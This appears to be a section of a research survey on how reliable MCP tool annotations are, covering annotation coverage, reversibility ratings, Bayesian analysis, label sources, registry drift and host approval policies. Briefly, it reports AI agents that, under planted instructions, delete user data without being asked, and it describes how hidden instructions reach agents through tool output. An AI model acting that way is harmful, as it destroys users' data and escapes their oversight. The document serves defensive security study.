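Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, studied servers that people install on their own computers. Afsar drew 400 at random from the 7,258 that the registry listed on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password. The 195 that worked offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no hints.

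The lowest figure comes from Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. They found annotations on 325 of the 1,856 tools they collected from 100 servers with many GitHub stars.

| Tools counted | Number of tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Remote servers in the registry | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same, without pipeworx-io | 54,064 | 52.8% |
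| Random draw of locally run servers | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Much-starred servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 17.5% |

Leaving out one publisher closes about two-thirds of the gap between the census and the random draw. The two studies also cover different parts of the registry, since Trofimov and Novikov could not reach servers that run only on the user's computer and Afsar studied only those. Counting tools instead of servers matters too, because it gives a server with 300 tools 300 times the weight of a server with one.

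Popularity does not consistently explain the differences. When Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 58.5% of the tools had hints, well above the share in the random draw. Yet the GitHub servers with many stars had the fewest. Timing may partly explain this. Shi, Fu and colleagues searched for vulnerability reports in February 2026, and if they collected the tools at about the same time, their count is roughly half a year older than the other two.

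In the census, 65.8% of tools had a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes the value meaningless. A host could use the hint to sort only the 12.9% of all tools where it applied, and 3.1% of all tools were marked as possibly destructive. Unlike the coverage figures, these two hardly change when pipeworx-io is excluded (11.7% and 3.2%).

Afsar found that of the 194 working servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none. A missing label therefore reflects the habits of the server's author and gives almost no information about the particular tool, so it should not change the host's estimate that a call can be undone. Under MCP's defaults, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. That may be a sensible way to act, but it is too pessimistic as an estimate. A missing label could mean more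 on a server that labels its other tools, but such servers probably make up less than about 1.5% of the total, since Afsar found none among the 194.

### Hints compared with draft ratings

*Can You Undo It?* contains the most direct comparison of hints with reversibility. Waghmare and Sufi found usable hints for 481 of the 536 tools in their register, spread over 14 servers. They translated each tool's hints into one of their classes, R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), using these rules:

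1. A read-only tool is R0.
2. Any other open-world tool is R4.
3. A closed-world tool is R1 if it is marked non-destructive and R3 if it is marked destructive.

They filled in missing values from MCP's defaults. No combination of hints leads to R2, because the hints cannot express compensation. The table compares the result with the draft class in the register:

| Draft class | Read-only (R0) | Closed, non-destructive (R1) | Closed, destructive (R3) | Open-world (R4) | Total |
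|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 280 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 303 |
| R1, restorable | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 28 |
| R2, compensable | 0 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
| R3, hard to recover | 0 | 4 | 3 | 32 | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | 10 | 4 | 11 | 73 | 98 |
| Total | 292 | 18 | 17 | 154 | 481 |

The hints and the register give the same rating for 363 tools and different ratings for 118, or 24.5%. The hints give the more cautious rating in 85 of those cases and the less cautious one in 33. Many of the differences would not affect a host that asks for approval from R2 upwards. For example, 32 tools are R3 in the register and R4 according to their hints, and the host would ask about them either way. Using the hints instead of the register would change whether the host asks for only 61 tools. It would ask unnecessarily about 41 of them and run the other 20 without asking.

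The overall agreement is misleadingly high because 280 of the 363 matches are tools that do nothing to the outside world. For the 178 tools that change something according to the register, the two agree on only 83 (47%).

An author's label can be accurate even when the class derived from it differs from the register's. The translation rules are Waghmare and Sufi's own, and the hints were never meant to express these classes. For example, an author could truthfully mark a tool that adds an entry to an online calendar as open-world and non-destructive, and the rules would make it R4 even if another tool can remove the entry. The ten tools labelled read-only that the register puts in R4 are harder to explain this way. If the register is right about them, a host that trusted the label would have let an irreversible action through.

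### Descriptions compared with code

The 481-tool comparison sets one kind of label against another. A larger study compared what authors write about their tools with the code itself, although it looked at descriptions, not hints. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in the programming language Python. Their software checked each tool in three steps:

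1. It extracted the tool's name, inputs and description, and collected the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep.
2. It asked a language model two opposite questions, whether the description and code were consistent and whether they were inconsistent.
3. If the answers conflicted, it asked the model to weigh both sets of reasons and decide.

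The researchers checked 400 tools by hand. When the model was asked only whether a description was consistent with the code, it found 47% of the mismatches. When it was asked only whether the two were inconsistent, it found all of them, but more than a fifth of its alarms were false. The full procedure, which asks both questions, found 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alarms were false.

The software flagged 1,907 tools as having descriptions that didn't match their code. That is 9.93% of all the tools, or 11.2% of the 17,030 with a description it could check. The real share may be higher. In a hand-checked sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools, five of the unflagged ones were mismatches. If that rate holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, the software missed about 380, and the true share is about 13% of the 17,030 after subtracting false alarms. This estimate is rough because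 it depends on five tools.

In 24.8% of the mismatches, the main problem was a side effect that the description left out. One tool was supposed to save generated code to a file, but it also changed the file's permissions. Another was described as converting a PDF on the user's own computer, but it uploaded the PDF to an outside service, which no agent can reverse. The most common mismatch (35.4%) was a description that overstated what the code did. This usually just makes the agent fail at its task. However, one tool was described as asking the user before placing an order on an exchange, and it placed the order without asking.

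None of these percentages measures how often hints are wrong. An author can omit a side effect from the description and still correctly set `readOnlyHint` to false, or write a careful description and set the wrong hint. The study also counts heavy use of disk space or processing power as a side effect, which MCP's hints do not cover. Its most useful finding for a host may be that 183 servers, about 8% of the total, accounted for 60% of the mismatches. This is some reason to doubt all of a server's labels after one mismatch, provided that authors who are careless with descriptions are also careless with hints.

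### Bayes' rule applied to the 481 tools

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(U\mid H)}{P(\text{not }U\mid H)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not }U)}\times\frac{P(H\mid U)}{P(H\mid \text{not }U)}$$

Here $U$ means that a tool's effect is simply restorable, which covers R0 (nothing to undo) and R1. "Not $U$" covers R2 to R4, and $H$ is the hint. The first fraction on the right is the odds of $U$ before seeing the hint. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the hint appears on restorable tools with how often it appears on the others. A ratio of 1 means the hint carries no information.

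In the register, 150 of the 481 tools are not simply restorable, a base rate of 31%, so the odds in favour of restorable are 331 to 150, or about 2.2. The read-only hint appears on 282 of the 331 restorable tools (85.2%) and on 10 of the 150 others (6.7%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 12.8. For a tool with the hint, the new odds are 2.2 times 12.8, or about 28 to 1, which leaves a 3.4% chance that its effect is not simply restorable. This matches the table, where 10 of the 292 read-only tools are in R2 to R4.

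| What the host has seen | Not simply restorable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No hint yet | 150 of 481 | 31% |
| Read-only | 10 of 292 | 3.4% |
| Closed-world, non-destructive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Closed-world, destructive | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| Open-world, not read-only | 116 of 154 | 75% |

A closed-world, non-destructive label raises the chance that a tool is not simply restorable from 31% to 56%, because tools in that row are also not marked read-only. Of the 189 tools without a read-only label, 140 (74%) are not simply restorable. Compared with 74%, a closed-world, non-destructive label is mildly reassuring. A closed-world, destructive label raises the figure a little, and an open-world label leaves it almost unchanged.

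Most of the information is in `readOnlyHint`, because the great majority of read-only tools have no effect to undo. Once a host knows that a tool may change something, the other hints help much less in judging whether the agent could undo the change. The data may understate how much `destructiveHint` can help, though, because the translation rules put every open-world tool that isn't read-only in one group, whatever its `destructiveHint` value. That group contains 154 of the 189 tools.

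Counting compensable effects as reversible would not change the estimates much. The base rate would fall to 28%, the rate for read-only tools would stay at 3.4%, and the rate for closed-world, non-destructive tools would fall from 56% to 44%.

Some of these numbers are imprecise. If the 18 tools in the smallest non-destructive group were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for their 56% would be about 34% to 75%. For read-only tools, it would be about 2% to 6%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because tools on the same server tend to resemble each other and there are only 14 servers.

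A bigger problem is that the draft classes may be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi wrote them with help from AI, and Sufi reviewed some of the ratings and agreed with only about half of those. Ten more mistakes among the read-only tools would double the 3.4%. Someone rating a tool from its source code would normally also see its hints, which could make the ratings agree with the hints more often than independent ratings would. On the other hand, the 6.7% of risky tools marked read-only is not far from the 5.4% of pairings in which *When Neither Side Confirms* found an unconfirmed destructive tool with a reassuring label. That share rises to at least 10.6% when the tools the paper's search missed are included.

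The servers are also unusually well known. They include MCP's own reference servers and those of large vendors, whose authors probably take more care than most. The likelihood ratio for an obscure server should be lower than 12.8, but these data don't show how much lower.

### Adding authors who label everything read-only

The effect of trust can be worked out by supposing that a share $q$ of authors mark every tool read-only, whether from carelessness or malice, and that their tools are otherwise like everyone else's. The likelihood ratio of a read-only hint becomes

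$$\frac{0.852\,(1-q)+q}{0.067\,(1-q)+q}$$

If $q$ is one-fifth, the numerator is about 0.88 and the denominator about 0.25, so the ratio falls from 12.8 to about 3.5. The chance that a tool marked read-only is not simply restorable rises from 3.4% to about 11.5%. Of the 481 tools, about 330 would be marked read-only, including 8 mislabelled by the more careful authors and 30 by the others.

| Authors who mark everything read-only | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a "read-only" tool is not simply restorable |
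|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 3.4% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 11.5% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 21% |
| All | 1 | 31% |

The first few authors who label everything read-only lower the ratio the most. If one author in twenty does this, the ratio falls by about 40%. The ratio can never exceed $1/q$, where $q$ is the share of authors who do this. If a fifth of authors do, it cannot exceed 5, even if all the others label their tools perfectly. Beyond a certain point, a host gains more from learning who wrote a label than from better labelling by authors who are already careful.

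The example's figure of a fifth is not far-fetched, because uniform labels are fairly common. Trofimov and Novikov found that among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 23.3% gave every tool the same combination of hints, while 76.7% used more than one combination. The 23.3% is not a measure of careless labelling, since a server that only looks things up should mark all its tools read-only, though some of the uniform combinations may not have been read-only. The census did not test whether any of the labels were accurate.

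About four-fifths of the tools from pipeworx-io are annotated as read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. These labels may all be accurate, but they probably come from the same template, so a host that found one serious error among them would have to reconsider tens of thousands of labels.

The calculation assumes, generously, that dishonest authors' tools are no more dangerous than average. If that fifth of authors offered only tools whose effects cannot simply be undone, about 32% of all "read-only" tools would be in R2 to R4. A host's estimate would then be roughly the same with the label as without it.

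Warnings are less affected by authors who mark every tool read-only. These authors never publish a tool without the label, so in this example the chance for open-world tools not marked read-only stays at 75% for any value of $q$.

### Choosing a base rate

The 31% base rate counts every tool equally, but people install some tools far more often than others. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 published MCP tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the model. A language model did the sorting, and human experts agreed with it 81% of the time. Tools that act made up 36.0% of published tools but 64.8% of downloads.

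The register resembles the published tools, since 37% of its 481 tools change something. Reweighting it so that 64.8% do, with everything else in the table unchanged, raises the base rate from 31% to about 55% and the chance of trouble after a read-only hint from 3.4% to about 10%. That chance rises because there are more risky tools for the hint to be wrong about, although it is as reliable as before for each kind of tool. The share of downloads that went to tools that act rose from 27% to 65% over the study's 16 months, so a base rate can go out of date quickly.

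Downloads don't measure calls, however, and Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download figures. Counting calls gives a far lower number. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface for developers. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. R4, the register's closest match to this category, contains 20% of the 481 tools.

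Part of the gap arises because agents can call a file-reading tool hundreds of times in a session and send one email at the end. A tool's class also reflects the worst it can do, not what a typical call does. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where developers usually keep earlier versions of their files. Anthropic could not inspect the calls by hand for privacy reasons, and some may have been simulations. The sample also covers only Anthropic's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

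The choice between these base rates matters more than most of the hints do. In the register, an open-world tool that isn't read-only has a 47% chance of being in R4, and the likelihood ratio in favour of R4 is about 3.5. The same ratio gives a chance of only about 3% when the base rate is 0.8%. A host that asked for approval because of those hints would then be asking about a harmless or recoverable call about 97 times out of 100. This is only an illustration, because a ratio calculated from a list of tools may not hold for calls.

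A host could start from its own base rate instead of borrowing either of these. It already forwards every call, so it could record how often its users' agents needed to undo something and how often they succeeded.

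## Who writes the labels and whose word can be relied on

A read-only label is weaker evidence if some authors apply it to everything, so a host should know who wrote a label before deciding how much to rely on it. The server's developer usually writes the first label, but other people and programs can check it, override it or supply their own.

| Source of the label | Evidence behind it | Who gains if it is too reassuring | Who checks it |
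|---|---|---|---|
| Server's developer | Knowledge of the code | The developer, whose tool triggers fewer prompts | Nobody, unless a directory reviews it |
| Directory operator | The tool's definition and sometimes test calls | The operator, who can list more tools with less work | Developers who appeal and users who report problems |
| Host operator | Local backups, permissions and habits | The operator's own users, until something goes wrong | Colleagues or auditors, if anyone |
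| Independent registry | Published code and documentation | Nobody directly | Anyone who reads the published ratings |
| Language model | The tool's name, description and inputs | The developer who wrote the description | Anyone who compares the labels with the code |
| Program analysis | The source code | The developer, if the program misses something | Anyone who tests the program on known cases |

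### Developers and their templates

The office server's developer knows whether `delete_file` erases a file at once or moves it to a trash folder, and an outsider may be unable to find out. But the developer also benefits from a reassuring label, because many hosts skip the approval prompt for read-only tools and users dislike prompts. If the label is wrong, the user loses the files. The incentive can also influence honest developers. One who is unsure whether writing a log entry counts as a change has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

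In many cases, nobody decides how a tool should be labeled. In the July census of remote servers, 61.7% of tools sent all four hints, but a single publisher supplied nearly three-quarters of those tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* concludes that the presence of a hint "says little about whether it was chosen".

A generator can also work out the hints from a simpler declaration. StackOne's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026) describes how the company, which connects agents to business software, labels its whole catalogue. Developers declare one or more effects for each action (read, write, delete, search or execute), and software derives the hints from these. This is easier than setting four flags, and the results are consistent. But a mistake in a rule affects every tool that uses it. StackOne's rules set `destructiveHint` to true only for deletions. A developer would most naturally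 declare an action that overwrites a support ticket as a write. The action would then be labelled non-destructive, contrary to MCP's definition, unless the developer overrode the result.

### What directories check

OpenAI and Anthropic both run directories of tools for their own products and require labels on every tool. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require explicit values for `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. Publishers must verify their identity and can appeal if an automated review flags a label. According to *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the submission form once also required a written explanation of each label. OpenAI has since dropped this requirement.

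OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list a mismatch between a tool's hints and its behaviour as a common reason for rejection, but give no figures. They also settle some doubtful cases. For example, a tool that writes logs or starts a job is not read-only. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer whose submission was rejected suspected the cause was a tool that was labelled read-only but created a session on the company's server, and planned to set the read-only label to false.

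Anthropic requires a title and either `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint`, whichever applies. It also rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, such as a general `api_request` tool that takes the type of request as an input. Developers have to split such a tool, so the part that only reads can be accurately labeled read-only.

Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, an undated help page, attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. This is the only rejection figure either company has published, and the page does not give the number of submissions or the period. The figure covers missing labels, not wrong ones. A developer can fix a missing label in a minute by adding any value, so the requirement may do more to ensure that tools have labels than to make those labels accurate.

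Anthropic checks most submissions with an automatic scan. The submission portal flags missing annotations and sorts tools by what their labels declare. Anthropic also asks developers to confirm that they have run every tool themselves. Its reviewers test each tool only for listings that Anthropic selects for "Verified" status. Even then, a tool could return the right answer while changing something the reviewer doesn't check.

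The directories also give `destructiveHint` slightly different meanings. OpenAI wants it set to true for irreversible effects as well as destructive ones, including messages that the sender can't recall. Anthropic wants it set to true for tools that "modify or delete data". For three office tools, the definitions give these values:

| Tool | MCP's schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_file`, which never overwrites | false | false | Unclear |
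| `send_report`, which emails a file | false | true | Unclear |
| `trash_file`, which the agent can reverse | true | true | true |

OpenAI's definition of `destructiveHint: false` is the most useful for estimating reversibility, because it rules out irreversible effects. Its definition of `true` is less useful, because OpenAI specifies that being able to undo an action is not enough to label it `false`. But a host that receives the label cannot determine which definition the developer followed.

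### Host operators and independent raters

An office that runs its own host knows things that an outside labeller doesn't, such as whether last night's backup worked and whether the agent may restore from it. It also suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. Reversibility Classes, the five-level scheme in *Can You Undo It?*, therefore lets the host's operator raise or lower a tool's class and record the reason, but not lower the class of a tool that still discloses information. These overrides can be wrong, because the operator may never have seen the tool's code and may not notice when the backups stop.

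Independent raters have no tool to promote, but they work from published evidence and have to interpret it. The register in *Can You Undo It?* shows how much this can matter. When Sufi reviewed 150 of its draft ratings, only 75 stayed the same, and nearly all the changes were to a more severe class:

| Class | Draft | After review |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 29 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 2 |
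| R2, compensable | 18 | 26 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 26 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 65 |
| Unrated, for lack of evidence about the code | 0 | 2 |

The "restorable" class almost disappeared. A host that asks for approval at R2 and above would run 65 of these tools without asking under the draft ratings, but only 31 under Sufi's. Some disagreements were about who could carry out the recovery and whether to count a possible failure.

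AI helped with both the draft and the review, so the two sets of ratings may share mistakes, and their 75 matches are not independent agreement. Sufi individually explained only the first nine ratings. The researchers proposed an experiment with three raters but did not run it, and they decline to calculate a standard agreement score.

The register also covers only a small share of tools. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted the names and descriptions of 1,328,233 tools from public source code, about 2,500 for every one the register rates. Shi and colleagues, in their study of descriptions that don't match the code, suggest that registries themselves should display side effects and whether anyone has verified them.

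### Labels inferred by a language model

A language model can label a tool within seconds, and some hosts already use a model to decide when to ask for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* lists the coding assistant Qwen Code as an example. But the model usually gets only the tool's name, description and inputs, all of which the developer wrote. If the description leaves out a side effect, the model's label will probably leave it out too.

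*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate such labels are when checked against the code. Its system used GPT-5.4 to predict, from tools' definitions alone, how easily instructions hidden in outside text could reach an agent through a tool's results. The system flagged 143 of 177 tools on 20 popular servers. Human evaluators labelled the flagged tools from the same definitions, then revised their labels after reading the source code, while the model's labels stayed the same.

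| What the label describes | Agreement from definitions | Agreement after reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outside text comes through intact | 83.9% | 67.1% |
| Whether the output can contain instructions | 86.7% | 62.9% |
| Whether the tool filters outside text | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Mean | 82.5% | 66.4% |

(A fourth label, on who could plant the text, brings the mean from definitions to 83.6%. The evaluators did not revise it, because the code adds no evidence about it.)

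The evaluators often agreed with the model because both made the same plausible guess from the same description. Agreement between a model and a person who reads only the definition is therefore poor evidence that a label is accurate. The evaluators were among the paper's authors, and the labels concern hidden instructions, not whether an action can be undone. Labels for reversibility might do better or worse, but the same problem applies to them. A reader can't tell from a description such as "Remove one file from the office folder" whether the file goes to the trash.

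### Labels derived from the code

Analysing a tool's code avoids relying on the developer's description. A program can find the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, follow the functions it calls in turn, and look for operations that write, delete or send data. If the program can follow every path and finds no such operation, a read-only label is well supported.

Finding a tool's main function in the code is already difficult. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) explains that developers register tools in many ways, which standard analysis programs often fail to recognise, and spread a tool's logic over several layers of code. Tang and colleagues wrote analysers for seven programming languages, which cover 89% of the 124,267 projects they collected. Their software finds each tool's main function but does not determine its effects.

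Simple searches for suspicious code also produce many false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for signs of security weaknesses and checked samples of the results by hand. While 39 of 42 warnings about software components without a fixed version were correct, only seven of 42 warnings that an attacker could inject commands were, because injection depends on where text ends up. A search for deletion commands would have a similar problem, since a tool might delete only a temporary file that it has just created.

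Remote services may have no public code to analyse. Zhang and colleagues found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry (16.0%) offered a remote address but neither a software package nor a link to source code. Even a server with public code may only pass requests to a company's private system. The code then shows, for example, that the tool sends an "archive" request, but not whether the company can reverse the action. The type of web request doesn't establish this either, and StackOne considers it too unreliable even for inferring `idempotentHint`.

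### When a tool changes after approval

A developer can change a tool after a reviewer has approved it. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and the description changed in 3.3%. About three-quarters of the servers did not change during the study, while the most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes.

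In Bharti's test, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about a fifth of the already listed servers that later changed their descriptions. Most of the servers that later changed their descriptions had never done so before, and new servers, which change most often, had no history to rank. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and checking the whole registry regularly.

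Kraishan looked at the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or address between versions, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of the moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The 51.1% is much higher than Bharti's figures mainly because Kraishan excluded servers with only one version. The servers that changed make up 21% of all 21,643 servers, close to the 19.1% that Bharti measured over 89 days.

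Neither study measured how often hints change, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. A tool's effects can also become harder to undo without any reason for its hints to change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of GitHub's `create_repository` tool. If an agent supplies only a name, version 1.3 of the server creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. Both versions only add a repository, so their hints have no reason to differ, but strangers can copy a public repository before the agent deletes it. An administrator who went back to version 1.3 after a fault would make the effects of the same call harder to undo.

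OpenAI regularly fetches the tools of each server in its directory and compares them with the published definitions. If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. Moving a server to a different host requires a new plugin. But OpenAI keeps only the definition, not the server's code, so a change in behaviour takes effect before any scan can find it.

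Anthropic lets developers change the tools of a server listed in its directory without resubmitting them. Its directory policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews", but in July 2026 Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review". A host that relies on a directory's approval should therefore ask whether the operator has checked the tool and when it last did so.

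### What pinning and signing prove

A host can guard against some changes to a tool's definition by pinning it. When a user approves the tool, the host stores a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If the hash is different the next time the host fetches the definition, the host can ask the user to approve the tool again.

Many hosts don't do this. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test server that changed its `read_file` tool during a session. The tool kept its name and description but lost a restriction on which files it could read, and gained an input for a web address. Such a tool could send a private file to a stranger, which no agent can undo. MCP's official toolkits for TypeScript and Python sent the altered call without comparing the definitions. In the code editor VS Code, a user's approval survives such a change because it is attached to the tool's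 name. The security scanner mcp-scan missed the change because it had hashed only the description.

Pinning the whole definition would have caught the change, but it also flags harmless edits. *SchemaCaps* compared pinning with three more selective rules. Pinning flagged 2,911 changes, while the other rules flagged between 1,320 and 1,552. Each total includes 907 newly added tools.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved a tool's definition, so nobody else can alter it unnoticed. This helps a host that trusts the publisher, but the signature doesn't show that the labels are true, because a publisher can also sign false ones.

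Neither method detects a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly called 59 tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks, keeping each server at a fixed version. Even so, seven tools began to give different responses, three of them after the researchers reinstalled the same version. Their system records responses to test calls when someone first approves a tool, then later repeats some of the calls to check whether the responses still match.

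| What the host compares | What a match proves | What may still have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the description | The description is the same | Inputs, hints and behaviour |
| Hash of the whole definition | The description, inputs and hints are the same | Behaviour |
| Version of an installed package | The same release is still installed | Other software it loads and services it contacts |
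| Responses to test calls | The tool answers those calls as before | Responses to other calls, and hidden side effects |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a tool could secretly send data elsewhere and still pass their test if its responses stayed the same. Test calls are also easier to make with tools that only read, because the host has to delete something to check whether `delete_file` still behaves as it did.

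## What happens when software acts on the labels

Even a carefully checked label protects nobody unless the host's behaviour depends on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Junwei Yao, Zike Yang and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and found that marking a tool destructive made no difference in 39 of them.

### How often anyone asks the user

Besides the host's approval prompt, MCP has elicitation, in which the server sends the host a question for the user. Some hosts don't support this, and the specification leaves open whether the server should then refuse or go ahead.

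To study servers, Yao and colleagues took the 200 projects with the most GitHub stars and 800 others at random from the 17,554 public projects in MCP's official registry that suited their software. A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. The researchers set aside 100 of these that they had used to develop the program, then drew a sample of 366 from the rest. Two language models from different companies classified each tool from its code, and a third settled disagreements. This process classified 269 of the 366 tools as destructive.

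A tool counted as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is closer to irreversibility than MCP's own. Two people checked 60 of the tools. They felt sure about 56 and disagreed with the models about five of those. All five involved actions, such as renaming a project, that the models called destructive and the people considered reversible or harmless.

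The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) run without the server asking for confirmation. Most of the others accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself, for example by adding `confirm: true` to the call. Elicitation, in which the server asks the user a question through the host, is rare and often ineffective. Of 168 tools that use it by default, 130 can still run when the host cannot pass on the question. Some server authors leave confirmation to the host. One server for mapping software skips its own by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

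Most hosts in the study don't act on the labels. The 41 hosts are all popular projects. Of these, 25 are applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 are software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build agents. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary tool call through each host's code. A second agent from another company repeated this for 20 hosts and reached the same result every time.

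| Default before an ordinary tool call | Hosts |
|---|---|
| No approval step | 32 |
| The host prompts the user | 7 |
| The tool's hints decide (Codex CLI) | 1 |
| A language model decides (Qwen Code) | 1 |

The 32 hosts without an approval step include all 16 SDKs. Most of the SDKs let programmers add one, but none turns it on by default. When connected to a test server with a note-deletion tool marked destructive, five of seven hosts deleted the note without asking. In tests with planted instructions, some low-cost models made deletions the user never requested.

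Marking a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 hosts, because each host either would have prompted the user anyway or ignores the label and doesn't prompt. Labels that suggest a tool is safe have slightly more influence. The code editor VS Code normally prompts, but not for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the prompt if a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or if it is marked non-destructive and closed-world. Vaughan, in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, adds that Codex users can block all of an app's destructive tools with one setting, but that it would not block a deletion tool wrongly marked read-only.

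### What would change if hosts followed the defaults

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. They then recalculated the result for three possible changes. These are the figures for the 25 applications:

| Policy | Destructive tool runs without approval | Server refuses the call | User must approve a harmless tool |
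|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Hosts prompt unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Servers refuse if the host cannot pass on their question | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last column covers only tools that the program had flagged and the models then judged harmless, so it does not give the share of all harmless calls that would need approval. All the figures count pairs of tools and applications, so each application has equal weight regardless of how many people use it. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, would lower the current 60.7% to 47.5%.

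The policy in the third row follows MCP's cautious defaults. Nearly all the improvement comes from prompting the user about tools that have no reassuring label, so the labels only spare them some prompts.

The 5.4% in that row is too low for destructive tools in general, because the program missed most of them. In 40 projects whose tools the researchers listed in full, it failed to flag 83% of the destructive ones. Including missed tools raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could reduce the figure by skipping prompts only for tools marked read-only. It would then prompt for tools wrongly marked non-destructive, but users would see even more prompts.

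Too many prompts can also lead to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the host approved actions automatically, which some users had chosen to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompts gave too little information. Someone asked to approve `python3 setup.py`, for instance, can't tell from the command what the script will do to their files. Reports of damage leave out the times a prompt worked, so these numbers don't measure how often prompts fail.

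Hints could make prompts more informative, but as of March 2026 no MCP client displayed them in prompts, according to the Model Context Protocol's blog. No client let users filter tools by hint either. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had turned on.

### When a prompt is worth its cost

A host can decide whether to skip a prompt by comparing two costs. Skipping makes sense only if

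$$p \times L < c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the call causes irreversible harm, $L$ is the cost of that harm, and $c$ is the cost of asking. Dividing both sides by $p$ shows that asking is worthwhile once the harm costs more than $1/p$ times as much as a prompt.

In the earlier comparison of hints with draft ratings, 3.4% of tools marked read-only were rated irreversible. If a host used that figure for $p$, asking would be worthwhile once the harm cost about 29 times as much as a prompt. If a prompt takes ten seconds of the user's time, the host should ask whenever a mistake would cost the user more than about five minutes. The same ratings give much lower thresholds for other tools:

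| What the host has seen | Tools rated irreversible | Ask if the harm costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 10 of 292 | 29 prompts |
| No hint yet | 98 of 481 | 5 prompts |
| Open-world, not read-only | 73 of 154 | 2 prompts |

These thresholds are too low for most calls, because an irreversible action does harm only if it is also a mistake. A user who asks an agent to email a report usually wants the email to go out. Suppose one call in a hundred is a mistake, whatever the tool. For tools marked read-only, $p$ then falls to 0.034%, and asking is worthwhile only if the harm would be at least as bad as having to answer about 2,900 prompts, which would take the user roughly eight hours. An office might therefore skip these prompts for a meeting-room calendar but keep them for its payroll system.

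The rule also assumes that the user catches every mistake. If users notice only half of the bad calls they are shown, asking prevents only half of the expected harm, so the threshold doubles. Each extra prompt may make users less attentive to later ones. If so, the burden of asking is more than the ten seconds it takes, and it rises with the number of prompts the user has already seen.

A host can't simplify the rule by always asking when the probability exceeds a fixed threshold. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which studies when an assistant should act, ask or do nothing, shows that such a threshold may not be the best policy when other features of the actions vary. For example, a host that prompted whenever $p$ exceeded 1% would treat losing a lunch order the same as losing a contract.

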